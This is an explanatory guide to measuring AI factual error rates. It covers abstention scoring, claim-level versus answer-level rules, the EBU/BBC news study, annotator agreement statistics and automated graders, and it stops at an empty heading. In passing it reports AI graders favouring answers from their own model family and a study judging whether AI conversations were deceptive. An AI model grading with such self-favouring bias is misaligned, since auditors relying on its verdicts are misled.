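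OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second on accuracy in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, so they got at most about 4% of all questions wrong, compared with 12% for Claude Fable 5.2. But their net scores were at most 64, so they got at most about 66% right. A user might prefer the model that is right more often if they can check its answers, and otherwise the one that is wrong less often.

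LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model that knows little can still achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question it would get wrong. The net score has a similar weakness. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model abstaining on every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth of the 36 models they first tested.

Counting only attempted questions can be just as misleading. On SimpleQA Verified in 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were each right on about 54% of the questions they attempted. But GPT-5 attempted 95% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 only 36%, so GPT-5 was wrong on 44% of all questions and Claude Opus 4 on 16%.

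A single score requires choosing a penalty for wrong answers. Wei and colleagues suggest giving one point for a right answer, none for an abstention and −k for a wrong one. A system with a chance q of being right then gains by answering when q − k(1 − q) is above zero, or equivalently when q is above k / (1 + k). With no penalty, it should always guess. With k = 1, as in the net score, it should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%, and with k = 9, when that chance is above 90%. Claude Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to −29 if k rose from 1 to 9. No value of k suits every use, since a wrong drug dose does far more harm than a wrong film date.

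The auditor should therefore publish the right, wrong and abstained answers together, each as a share of all answers, and show partly correct answers separately. Suppose Marlow is right on 90% of questions, wrong on 7.3% and abstains on 2.7%. After an update, it is right on 70%, wrong on 5% and abstains on 25%. The error rate has fallen by almost a third and the hallucination rate has dropped from 73% to 17%, but users now get two million fewer correct answers a month. Readers can see that loss only if the auditor publishes the full set of shares.

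## Counting partly correct answers

A long reply can be mostly right and still contain a mistake. Suppose someone asks Marlow how to renew a passport, and the reply makes ten factual claims. Eight are true, including the fee and the waiting time. The other two misstate the number of pages in a passport and the year the passport office moved to its present building. Neither mistake would affect the application, so whether the reply counts as an error depends on the scoring rule.

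### Four scoring rules

In the table, m is the number of claims in an answer and w is the number of wrong ones.

| Rule | Error rate | Passport reply | Natural use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | Share of answers with w of 1 or more | Wrong | Text that people will copy without checking |
| Material error | Share of answers with at least one error that could mislead the user about something important | Not wrong | Estimating how often users could be misled |
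| Partial credit | Average of w / m over all answers | 0.2 wrong | Comparing versions of a system |
| Single claims | Total of w / total of m | 2 wrong claims out of 10 | Estimating how much correction a body of text needs |

The last two rules give the same error rate for a single answer but can differ over several, because counting claims gives long answers more weight. If Marlow also gives a two-claim answer with no errors, partial credit averages 20% and 0% to get 10%, while counting claims gives 2 errors in 12 claims, or 17%.

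The best-known form of partial credit is FActScore, introduced by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023). They had three AI systems write short biographies, then split each biography into single claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. A system's score is the average share of supported claims per biography, leaving out the biographies it declined to write. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%. Min and colleagues objected to the any-error rule because it scores an answer with two thirds of its claims supported the same as an answer with one tenth supported.

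FActScore and the other two rules that ignore severity weight all claims equally. If Marlow's two mistakes had been about the fee and the waiting time, only the material-error rule would have given a different result. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how much this matters. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then falsify the most important fact in every answer. For questions with a single right answer, the average FActScore fell only from 83% to 77%. The share of answers with at least one unsupported vital claim rose from 45% to 90%. The 45% for unaltered answers looks high, perhaps because an AI model decided which claims were vital and its reference documents did not cover all of them.

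None of the four rules detects omissions. When Wanner and colleagues deleted the key fact instead of falsifying it, the FActScore stayed at about 83%. Some researchers therefore combine the share of claims that are correct with the number of correct claims relative to a target K. *FactReasoner* (2025) gives an example with 14 claims, six of them supported, and sets K at 7. The combined score is 0.57, although only 43% of the claims are supported. With K at 20, the same answer would score 0.35. Because the choice of K is fairly arbitrary, an auditor would do better to list the facts that a complete answer needs and report missing ones separately.

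### From wrong claims to wrong answers

If each claim has the same chance c of being wrong, and errors are independent, an answer with m claims is free of errors with probability (1 − c)^m. The answer-level rate under the any-error rule is then

share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − c)^m

With a claim-level rate of 2%, about 18% of ten-claim answers contain an error, as do 64% of fifty-claim answers.

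Real errors tend to cluster. One outdated web page can supply several false figures, and a system that confuses two people with the same name will get many details wrong at once. Questions also differ in difficulty. Suppose the claim-level error rate is 0.5% in nine tenths of a system's answers and 15.5% in the rest, which cover harder subjects. The average is still 2%, but only 12.5% of ten-claim answers contain an error, even if errors within each answer are independent. Clustering lowers the answer-level rate because extra errors in an already wrong answer do not increase the number of wrong answers. With the same 2% average, the answer-level rate can range from 2%, if every claim in each wrong answer is false, to 20%, if no answer has more than one error.

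*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for 18 AI agents, each a model paired with the software that runs it. The agents answered 230 financial questions taken from real requests. The table's "expected" column shows the result of applying the independence formula to the average answer length.

| Agent | Claims per answer | Wrong claims | Answers with a wrong claim, expected | Answers with a wrong claim, observed |
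|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex CLI | 46 | 0.09% | 4% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi | 127 | 0.62% | 55% | 42% |
| DuMate | 39 | 2.38% | 61% | 42% |
| Seed-2.1-pro on Trae Work | 49 | 2.13% | 65% | 47% |

The observed rate is lower than the expected one in every row. Variation in answer length explains part of the gap, but clustering probably explains much of it. DuMate's affected answers contain about 2.2 wrong claims each, whereas they would contain about 1.5 if errors were independent. An auditor who has only a claim-level rate therefore cannot reliably calculate the answer-level rate, and needs to score whole answers as well.

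These figures leave out some errors. Zhou and colleagues counted a claim as wrong only if outside evidence refuted it and the agent's own research did not support it. In one answer, DeepSeek copied a wrong inflation figure from someone's reading notes on an investment book. That error did not count, though it would under Marlow's rule.

### Why length changes the comparison

DeepSeek on Pi and DuMate have the same answer-level error rate, 42%, but DuMate's claim-level error rate is almost four times as high. DeepSeek's answers are more than three times as long as DuMate's, so each one has many more chances to contain a mistake.

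Length has a similar effect within one system. Zhou and colleagues sorted answers from another model, Kimi K3, into four groups by number of claims. From the shortest group to the longest, the share of answers with at least one unconfirmed claim (refuted or impossible to verify) rose from 43% to 81%, while the share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%.

Padding can even move the two rates in opposite directions. In the passport audit from the first section, where each answer made two claims and only the fee was wrong, the claim-level rate was 4.5% and the answer-level rate was 9%. If the system adds eight background facts to each answer, each with a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the claim-level rate falls to 1.3% and the answer-level rate rises to about 12.6%, although the fee is wrong just as often as before.

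However, Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones. When this happens, a longer answer looks worse on both measures. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) considers three possible reasons: early mistakes lead to later ones, a long text is harder to keep consistent, and a model uses its most reliable knowledge first. An auditor should publish the average number of claims per answer alongside either rate, so that readers can tell whether length might explain a difference.

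### How splitting text into claims can go wrong

Claim-level error rates also depend on how an auditor divides the text into claims. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a short text stating that France is in Europe and that its 2026 population was 64.5 million, excluding the overseas departments. One widely used tool extracts two claims from this text, and another extracts four. If only the year were wrong, the error rate would be 50% with the first tool and 25% with the second.

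Neither way of splitting is clearly right. The first tool rejects a whole sentence because of one wrong detail. The second produces "France has a population of 64.5 million" without the year or territory the figure applies to, so a fact-checker might reject it even though the original was true. *TriQua* keeps the main claim and its qualifiers together for checking but counts them separately. On 157 biographies, its scores differed from human scores by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for the two older tools. Some of the difference from human scores comes from mistakes in checking the claims, not from how they were split.

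Splitting can also hide errors:

- *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes true facts about different people who share a name. Each fact is in Wikipedia, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%, though a reader would come away with a false picture.
- In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the software sometimes left a statement with several parts in one piece, then accepted all of it on evidence for only some of the parts.
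- *ConflictScore* (2026) warns that a careful statement with exceptions may score differently as one qualified claim than as several simple ones.

Software usually extracts claims from an answer faithfully. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims and found one that misrepresented the original answer and 13 that made no sense without their context. Deciding how many claims an answer contains seems harder. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) reports on 50 sets of claims that a small model extracted from biomedical answers. Twelve sets split one fact into several claims, eight merged separate facts, and three included a claim that was not in the answer.

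Splitting true claims more finely than false ones makes a system look more accurate when an audit reports a claim-level rate. Needless splitting does not affect results under the any-error and material-error rules, because it does not change the verdict on the whole answer, and *MedRAGChecker* treats it as harmless for that reason. An auditor who publishes a claim-level rate should fix the splitting method in advance, use it for every system, and publish the extracted claims.

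### The EBU and BBC study

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a 14-language study of news answers that graded errors by severity. Its 22 broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Finland's broadcaster took part in both Finnish and Swedish, so a full set would have been 30 × 4 × 23, or 2,760 answers. Refusals, failed attempts and missing evaluations reduced this to 2,709.

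The broadcasters' journalists, 271 in all, rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising (adding opinions that the source did not contain) and context. For accuracy, the scale was:

- no issues: the answer is completely accurate;
- some issues: minor inaccuracies that would not materially mislead the reader;
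- significant issues: inaccuracies that could materially mislead the reader;
- don't know.

Counting only "significant" issues is therefore a material-error rule, and counting "some or significant" issues is close to an any-error rule. The EBU published the counts for each assistant. Across all four, 464 answers had significant accuracy issues, 840 had some issues, 1,364 had none and 41 were rated "don't know". Of all 2,709 answers, 17% had a significant accuracy issue and 48% had either kind.

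| Assistant | Significant accuracy issue | Some or significant accuracy issue | Significant issue of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20% | 51% | 36% |
| Copilot | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| Gemini | 14% | 50% | 76% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 46% | 30% |
| All | 17% | 48% | 45% |

The study's headline figure was the 45% in the bottom right-hand corner. It includes answers with poor sourcing or missing context, even if everything in them was true. Sourcing was the largest problem, with significant issues in 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's. Gemini had the lowest rate of significant accuracy issues but by far the highest rate of significant issues overall, so it ranks first or last depending on the measure. The EBU's own figure for accuracy issues is 20% because it also includes misquotations, which the journalists rated separately.

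One news report ran under the headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. This is roughly right, because 48% of the answers had at least a minor inaccuracy, but only by coincidence, since the headline was based on a 45% figure that measures something else.

Even the 48% may understate the share of answers with any error, because the journalists gave each answer one overall rating for accuracy. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compared overall ratings of medical answers with judgements of their separate sections. Of the answers with at least three sections that received the highest possible overall rating for accuracy, most had an error in at least one section. People who rate a whole answer seem to overlook or excuse errors in its details.

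The EBU began with popular searches by BBC audiences, added data of its own, and kept the 30 questions on which the most broadcasters had published material, so the questions were not a random sample. It did not try to trick the assistants. Results varied greatly by question. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" A different 30 questions could have produced a noticeably different total. Because the 2,709 answers all respond to the same 30 questions, they also carry less information than the same number of answers to unrelated questions would.

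The broadcasters also began each prompt with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and those that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks during the test. Few users would add such a request. It might have improved accuracy by steering the assistants towards careful journalism, or reduced it by steering them towards one broadcaster's older articles. Asking some of the questions without the request would have shown how much it affected accuracy.

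After the journalists finished, teams at each broadcaster checked whether every "significant" rating was supported by evidence and correctly classified. Like rechecking only the answers marked wrong, this was more likely to remove errors than to find missed ones, so it may have lowered the 17% slightly.

The study also compared the BBC's own answers with those from an earlier round in December 2024. The share with significant issues of any kind fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, and the share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%. The fall in accuracy issues is small enough to be due to chance. The EBU notes that it had to choose the later questions further in advance, so they included fewer fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants. Easier questions may explain some of the apparent improvement.

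### Partial credit or a material-error rule

Partial credit keeps information that a yes-or-no rule discards. If an update cuts the number of wrong claims in a typical answer from three to one, the partial-credit error rate falls, while the any-error rate may not change. But an average is hard to interpret. A partial-credit error rate of 2% could mean that one in five answers has one wrong claim out of ten, or that one in fifty is entirely false.

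Weighting errors by severity helps, but someone has to choose the weights. Zhou and colleagues deduct 3 points out of 100 for a minor error, 12 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as one that reverses the main conclusion. Eight minor errors therefore lower the score about as much as one critical error, although a critical error also caps the score at 60. To test the scheme, they asked financial experts to compare pairs of answers whose ranking the fact-check had reversed. Rankings based on the graded penalties matched the experts' preferences on 66% of these pairs, compared with 55% for a flat penalty of 8 points per wrong claim. Experts evidently care about more than the number of errors, but this does not establish that 3, 12 and 25 are the right penalties.

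A material-error rate is easier to understand because it can be stated as "one answer in six could mislead you about something important", but it depends heavily on what annotators count as material. In the EBU study, including minor inaccuracies raises the rate from 17% to 48%. Fogliato and colleagues changed only how much evidence their AI judge needed to mark a conversation as deceptive. On the same conversations, the failure rate was about 20% with the looser standard and below 10% with the stricter one. Written definitions with examples of borderline cases can narrow this range but will not remove it.

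The auditor can avoid much of the problem by publishing a full severity table, in which each answer appears once, under its worst error. For 1,000 of Marlow's answers, it might look like this:

| Worst error in the answer | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 90.0% |
| Minor: would not affect what the user believes about the question or does next | 45 | 4.5% |
| Material: could mislead the user about something important | 27 | 2.7% |
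| Dangerous: could cause serious injury | 1 | 0.1% |
| No answer given (abstention) | 27 | 2.7% |

A reader can add up the rows to get an any-error rate of 7.3% or a material-error rate of 2.8%. The auditor still has to name one primary measure before collecting any answers. Otherwise, a critic could lead with the 7.3% and the provider with the 0.1%.

For most audits aimed at the public, the material-error rate is probably the best primary measure, because it comes closest to what users want to know. The any-error rate is better when annotators cannot agree on what is material, or when the provider claims that its answers contain no errors. Partial credit and claim-level rates work well as secondary measures, especially for developers who want to know whether an update helped.

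## When annotators disagree

Two careful annotators can apply the same written rule to the same answer and reach different verdicts. The right response depends on the cause. Marlow's annotators might disagree about a reply on passports for any of these reasons:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | One annotator overlooks an out-of-date fee near the end of a long reply | More annotators for each answer |
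| Vague instructions | The reply gives a waiting time of three weeks, the true average is 19 days, and the rules set no tolerance | Better rules, applied again to every affected answer |
| Missing evidence | The reply gives the opening hours of a small local office, and neither annotator can confirm them | More research, such as a call to the office |
| Real dispute | The reply calls photographs taken at home "usually good enough", and two experienced passport officers disagree | Reporting the split |

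*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) lists five sources of disagreement: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. The table roughly combines the last two as "real dispute".

To find the source of a disagreement, the auditor can ask annotators to record a reason and a supporting link with every verdict, then show the two who disagree each other's notes. An annotator who made a mistake will usually concede at once. If both accept the same facts but read the rule differently, the rule is vague. If they still disagree after seeing the same evidence and applying a clear rule, the dispute is probably real.

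Even in medicine, real disputes may be less common than disagreement rates suggest. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which doctors judged whether an AI reply met a stated criterion. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They disagreed 28.0% of the time where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference (13.4%). Dropping the votes of seven outlier doctors lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points.

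However, these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and no doctor judged the same case twice, so the data cannot show how much of the rest came from slips. An auditor can measure slips by asking annotators to judge some answers again a few weeks later. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

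Better scoring rules can reduce disagreement. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal experts' agreement on correctness improved by 11% when they scored an answer point by point rather than giving one overall mark. Sometimes annotators disagree because they lack expertise rather than evidence. For *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three doctors compared simulated patients in 41 scenarios. One, a gastroenterologist, called the simulations "comparable" in 22 scenarios, mostly outside gastroenterology, and agreement rose sharply when the researchers excluded those scenarios.

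### Measuring agreement

Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 answers. Each flags five as wrong, but they agree on only two of those.

| | B: wrong | B: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| A: correct | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers that get the same verdict from both annotators, here 94%. That is only 3.5 percentage points above the 90.5% they would reach on average if each flagged 5% of the answers at random (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95).

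Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

To find the expected disagreement, the auditor pools all 200 verdicts and calculates the chance that two picked at random differ. Ten of the 200 are "wrong", so the chance is 2 × (10/200) × (190/199), or 0.0955. Alpha is 1 − 0.06 / 0.0955, which is also about 0.37. Unlike kappa, alpha can handle any number of annotators, missing verdicts and graded scales. Social scientists often look for an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8.

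The error rate in this example depends on how the auditor combines the verdicts. It is 2% if both annotators must flag an answer and 8% if one flag is enough. Either annotator working alone would have reported 5%.

### Why kappa falls when errors are rare

Suppose two annotators each catch 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flag 2% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent. When a quarter of the answers are wrong, they agree on 89% of answers and kappa is 0.68. When 1% are wrong, raw agreement rises to 96% but kappa falls to 0.22, although the annotators are just as skilled. Kappa falls because most of their flags are now false alarms, which they seldom share.

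Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox, and it is common in AI evaluations. *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026) reports near-zero chance-corrected agreement on whether simulated patients kept to their script, because experts judged that almost all of them did.

Some researchers prefer measures that stay high in such cases. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare several and recommend one called the B-statistic. But such measures can mislead an error audit. One of the paper's examples is equivalent to two annotators who each flag five answers out of 100 and never flag the same one. Raw agreement is 90%, the B-statistic is 0.895 and kappa is −0.05. Of the three, only kappa reflects the annotators' failure to agree on any error.

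Kappa alone is still hard to interpret, since a low value can reflect either poor annotators or rare errors. The auditor should publish it with the four counts in the table and two other figures that Shankar and Bangdiwala describe. Positive agreement is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags, and negative agreement is the same calculation for "correct" verdicts. In the worked example, positive agreement is 40% and negative agreement is 97%, so the annotators agree well about which answers are correct but poorly about which are wrong.

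High agreement does not prove that the verdicts are right. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can agree while misunderstanding the concept in the same way.

### How often experts disagree about AI answers

Experts disagree often enough to change an audit's result. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), doctors judged whether answers from five AI models were correct. Depending on the model, they agreed on 80% to 89% of answers, with an average kappa between 0.56 and 0.66.

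Annotators disagree more on finer scales. Two clinicians in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) rated AI tools for emergency triage from 1 to 6 on 13 qualities. Their scores matched exactly 49% of the time and came within one point 89% of the time. Their scores for the accuracy of the diagnosis matched exactly only 25% of the time.

Annotators can disagree seriously even when their overall reliability is respectable. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated chatbots' replies to simulated users at risk of suicide, with an overall reliability of 0.77. In their most common kind of disagreement, 27.5% of the 229 cases, one clinician chose "Best Practice" and another chose "High Potential for Harm".

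*LEXam* (2025) had three experts score 50 law exam answers on a scale from 0 to 10. Their scores differed by about two points on average, and kappa, weighted to penalise large gaps more heavily, was 0.49. The correlation between their scores was higher, at 0.70, but correlation is unaffected by consistent differences in strictness. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two lawyers rated an AI system's summaries of court judgments and gave identical marks 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the criterion.

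Checking single claims is not much easier. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), an audit of AI search, two annotators agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims. The researchers considered this sufficient and had one annotator judge each remaining claim. But with only 49 claims, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. If two annotators disagree on 12% of claims, their disagreements could easily outnumber a good answer system's real errors.

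### Annotator mistakes bias the error rate

It is tempting to think that slips cancel out in a large sample. They do so only if the number of errors that annotators miss happens to equal the number of false alarms. If e is the true error rate, d the share of wrong answers that an annotator flags (the detection rate) and f the share of correct answers that they flag (the false-alarm rate), then on average

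measured error rate = d × e + f × (1 − e)

The table uses an annotator with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%.

| True error rate | Measured error rate | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21.5% | 7% |
| 7.3% | 7.7% | 24% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 96% |

At a true error rate of 1%, 1,000 answers contain ten errors, and the annotator finds eight of them. The annotator also flags about 20 of the 990 correct answers, so false alarms outnumber the errors found by more than two to one. Like faulty reference answers, false alarms make differences between groups look smaller. Breaking news has 6.25 times the error rate of everyday facts in Marlow's log, but only about 4.2 times in this annotator's results.

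Faulty verdicts can outnumber real failures in practice too. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked questions from fifteen established benchmarks. On most of them, faulty questions or answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. Even so, every model still made at least one real error on most of the cleaned benchmarks.

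On long replies, annotators seem to have the opposite problem and miss many errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, medical professionals, students and AI researchers checked chatbots' medical answers section by section. An AI judge then looked for errors that these annotators had missed, and experts settled the disagreements. By the experts' verdicts, a typical first annotator had found only about 20% of the faulty sections. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the experts saw the AI judge's comments, some of which could have misled them. When medical experts reviewed another dataset in the same way, they confirmed 78% of the errors that the AI judge claimed human annotators had missed, though they used a broader definition of error than the original annotators had.

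### Majority vote

The simplest remedy is to have three annotators judge each answer and take the majority verdict. If each annotator catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 2% of correct ones, and they err independently, the majority catches 90% of wrong answers and flags only 0.1% of correct ones. The measured error rate is then 1.0% when the true rate is 1%, and 6.7% when it is 7.3%.

An auditor can get the same verdicts more cheaply by calling in the third annotator only when the first two disagree. For Marlow, they would disagree on about 6% of answers.

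Majority vote lowers the detection rate when annotators miss most errors. If each of three annotators catches only 20%, as in *Beyond Majority Vote*, the majority catches about 10%. Counting an answer as wrong when any of the three flags it would raise the detection rate to 49%, but also the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 6%. No way of counting votes will recover errors that nobody noticed, so an auditor in this situation needs to give annotators more time, shorter passages or better sources.

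### Expert adjudication

In adjudication, an expert settles the disagreements. A sound procedure has four steps:

1. Two annotators judge each answer separately and record their evidence.
2. Software picks out the answers on which they disagree.
3. An expert judges each of these without seeing the annotators' verdicts.
4. The expert then reads both sets of notes, makes a final decision and writes down the reason.

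The third step matters because a persuasive but mistaken note could sway the expert.

In a sample of 1,000 Marlow answers, 73 are wrong. Two annotators who each detect 80% of errors would disagree on about 60 answers, so an expert who reviews only their disagreements has far less to read. If the expert is always right, the final estimate of the error rate is about 7.0%, because both annotators miss only about three of the errors. If each annotator detected only 20% of errors, both would miss about 47 of the 73, and the expert would never see those answers.

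The auditor can correct for this by also sending the expert a random sample of the answers that both annotators passed. In the case with 20% detection rates, both would pass about 937 answers. An expert who checked 200 of them would find about ten errors, which implies about 47 in the whole group. Unlike the EBU's check of its "significant" ratings, this check can raise the estimated error rate as well as lower it.

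Experts also disagree with each other. When two medical experts adjudicated the same section for *Beyond Majority Vote*, they agreed 81% of the time, and pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Alpha for the medical experts was only 0.05, partly because they judged nearly all the sections to be faulty. Alpha falls when nearly all the verdicts are the same, whether errors are very rare or very common. An auditor should therefore have a second expert repeat some of the adjudications, and should publish how often the two agree.

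### The Dawid and Skene model

Majority vote gives a careful annotator and a careless one equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a model that estimates each annotator's accuracy without knowing the right verdicts. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to recover patients' "true response" from recorded answers. For an audit, the method works like this:

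1. Give each answer a provisional chance of being wrong, such as the share of annotators who flagged it.
2. Treating those chances as correct, estimate the overall error rate and each annotator's detection and false-alarm rates.
3. Use these rates to recalculate each answer's chance of being wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. For each answer, let P be the probability of the observed verdicts if the answer is wrong, and Q their probability if it is correct. Then

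chance that the answer is wrong = e × P / (e × P + (1 − e) × Q)

The model assumes that annotators err independently, so P is a product with one factor per annotator, which is d if the annotator flagged the answer and 1 − d if not. Q is the same product with f in place of d.

Suppose annotators A and B each flag 80% of wrong answers and 2% of correct ones, while C, who is careless, flags 60% and 20%. If 7.3% of all answers are wrong, an answer flagged only by A has a 24% chance of being wrong, and one flagged only by C has a 1% chance. The chance is 98% if only A and B flag the answer, and 66% if only A and C do. To estimate the error rate, the auditor should average these chances over all answers, because rounding each one to "wrong" or "correct" discards information.

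Two annotators' verdicts are not enough to estimate the error rate. Their verdicts on each answer can combine in four ways, and because the four shares must add up to 100%, only three are independent. The model has five unknowns, which are the error rate and two rates for each annotator. With three annotators, there are seven independent shares and seven unknowns. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, prove that three judges suffice if they err independently and each does better than chance.

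The independence assumption is the weak point, because annotators often use the same search engine and find the same errors hard to spot. Suppose Marlow's true error rate is 7.3%, and half of its wrong answers repeat a mistake found on popular websites. Annotators flag these no more often than correct answers (2% of the time), but catch 80% of the other errors, so they catch only 41% of errors overall. Their verdicts will have the same distribution as those for a system with a 3.65% error rate and annotators who catch 80% of errors, and fitting the model will give those figures. Adding more annotators with the same blind spot would not reveal the problem.

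Ameur and colleagues simulated three AI judges whose mistakes became increasingly dependent on one another. The average error in the estimated success rate grew from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. When humans checked a random 10% of cases, the average error stayed at or below 1 point. Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend a random human check as the default when there is money for one.

Medical researchers use the same kind of model to assess diagnostic tests and have reached similar conclusions. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, found that such models fitted poorly when a disease was rare, and that researchers then needed a reliable diagnosis for at least some patients. The equivalent for an audit is a random subset of answers that experts have researched thoroughly. The simple model can still be useful, though. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity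 and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence was much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth, which is what an audit does when it relies on a single annotator.

### Disagreement as information

All three methods end with one verdict for each answer, which some researchers say discards useful information. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that disagreement between annotators can be a sign that a text has several reasonable interpretations. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose the better of two AI replies. The annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and annotation error accounted for less than a quarter of those disagreements.

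By this argument, auditors should not treat a three-to-two vote and a unanimous one as the same result. A split vote may mean that users will also read the question in different ways. Auditors can keep this information by scoring each answer as the fraction of annotators who flagged it as wrong, so that two flags out of five count as 0.4 of an error. The resulting error rate is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator would call a randomly chosen answer wrong.

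Scoring a reply by the share of annotators who call it wrong suits questions of taste better than questions of fact. If a passport costs 90 crowns and a reply gives a different fee, the reply is wrong even if two of five annotators overlook the error. An audit also needs one rule for combining verdicts, fixed in advance like its primary measure, because the same verdicts on 100 answers gave error rates of 2% and 8% under different rules.

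The auditor can satisfy both sides by first correcting slips and vague rules, then publishing what remains unsettled. Suppose that after adjudication, 68 of 1,000 Marlow answers are wrong and 919 are correct. Nobody can find the evidence needed to settle another four, and experts disagree about the remaining nine despite having the same evidence. If the plan counts only settled errors, the headline rate is 6.8%, and the auditor adds that it would be 8.1% if every unsettled answer were wrong. If the gap were much larger, such as 6.8% to 15%, the auditor would need to do more research or write clearer rules before publishing a headline rate.

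## Using and correcting automated graders

Checking 10,000 answers by hand would take 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each, so many auditors use an automated grader. This is an AI model that reads the question, the answer and usually a reference answer, then flags the answer as wrong or passes it. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) puts the cost of a simple grader at about $0.0008 per answer, or about $8 for all 10,000.

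Automated graders make mistakes, so the share of answers they flag can differ from the true error rate. An auditor can correct for these mistakes by having people judge some of the same answers.

### How graders err

Automated graders can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a grader agreed with two people 92.9% and 90.6% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 92.7% of the time. But high agreement does not guarantee an accurate error rate. A grader that is right about 95% of answers can still mark 10% of them wrong when only 5.9% are, if most of its mistakes are false alarms.

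Whether a grader tends to pass wrong answers or flag correct ones depends partly on the information it is given. Feng and colleagues tested graders on 384 short factual answers that people had researched. A grader given only the reference answers missed 2.7% of the wrong answers but flagged 19.8% of the correct ones, mostly because the references were incomplete or out of date. These rates may not hold elsewhere, because the sample was stratified partly by whether answers matched the references. When the researchers gave the grader facts from Wikipedia and a structured form to fill in, it flagged about 8% of correct answers but missed about 7% of wrong ones. Graders with no reference answer tend to pass too many wrong answers.

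Running a grader several times and averaging its verdicts reduces random variation but not the mistakes it makes every time. People should judge the answers that a grader declines to judge. In earlier tests by Feng and colleagues, 79% to 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct, so leaving them out would have raised the measured error rate.

Some graders also favour answers from related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI models ranked eight answers to medical questions without knowing which model wrote each one. They ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than models from other families did. On *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, comparisons between models stayed much the same whichever model did the grading, so the problem may depend on the task. Choosing a grader from a company whose systems are not in the audit gives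 only partial protection, because earlier research cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that graders favour other models that behave like them.

### The correction formula

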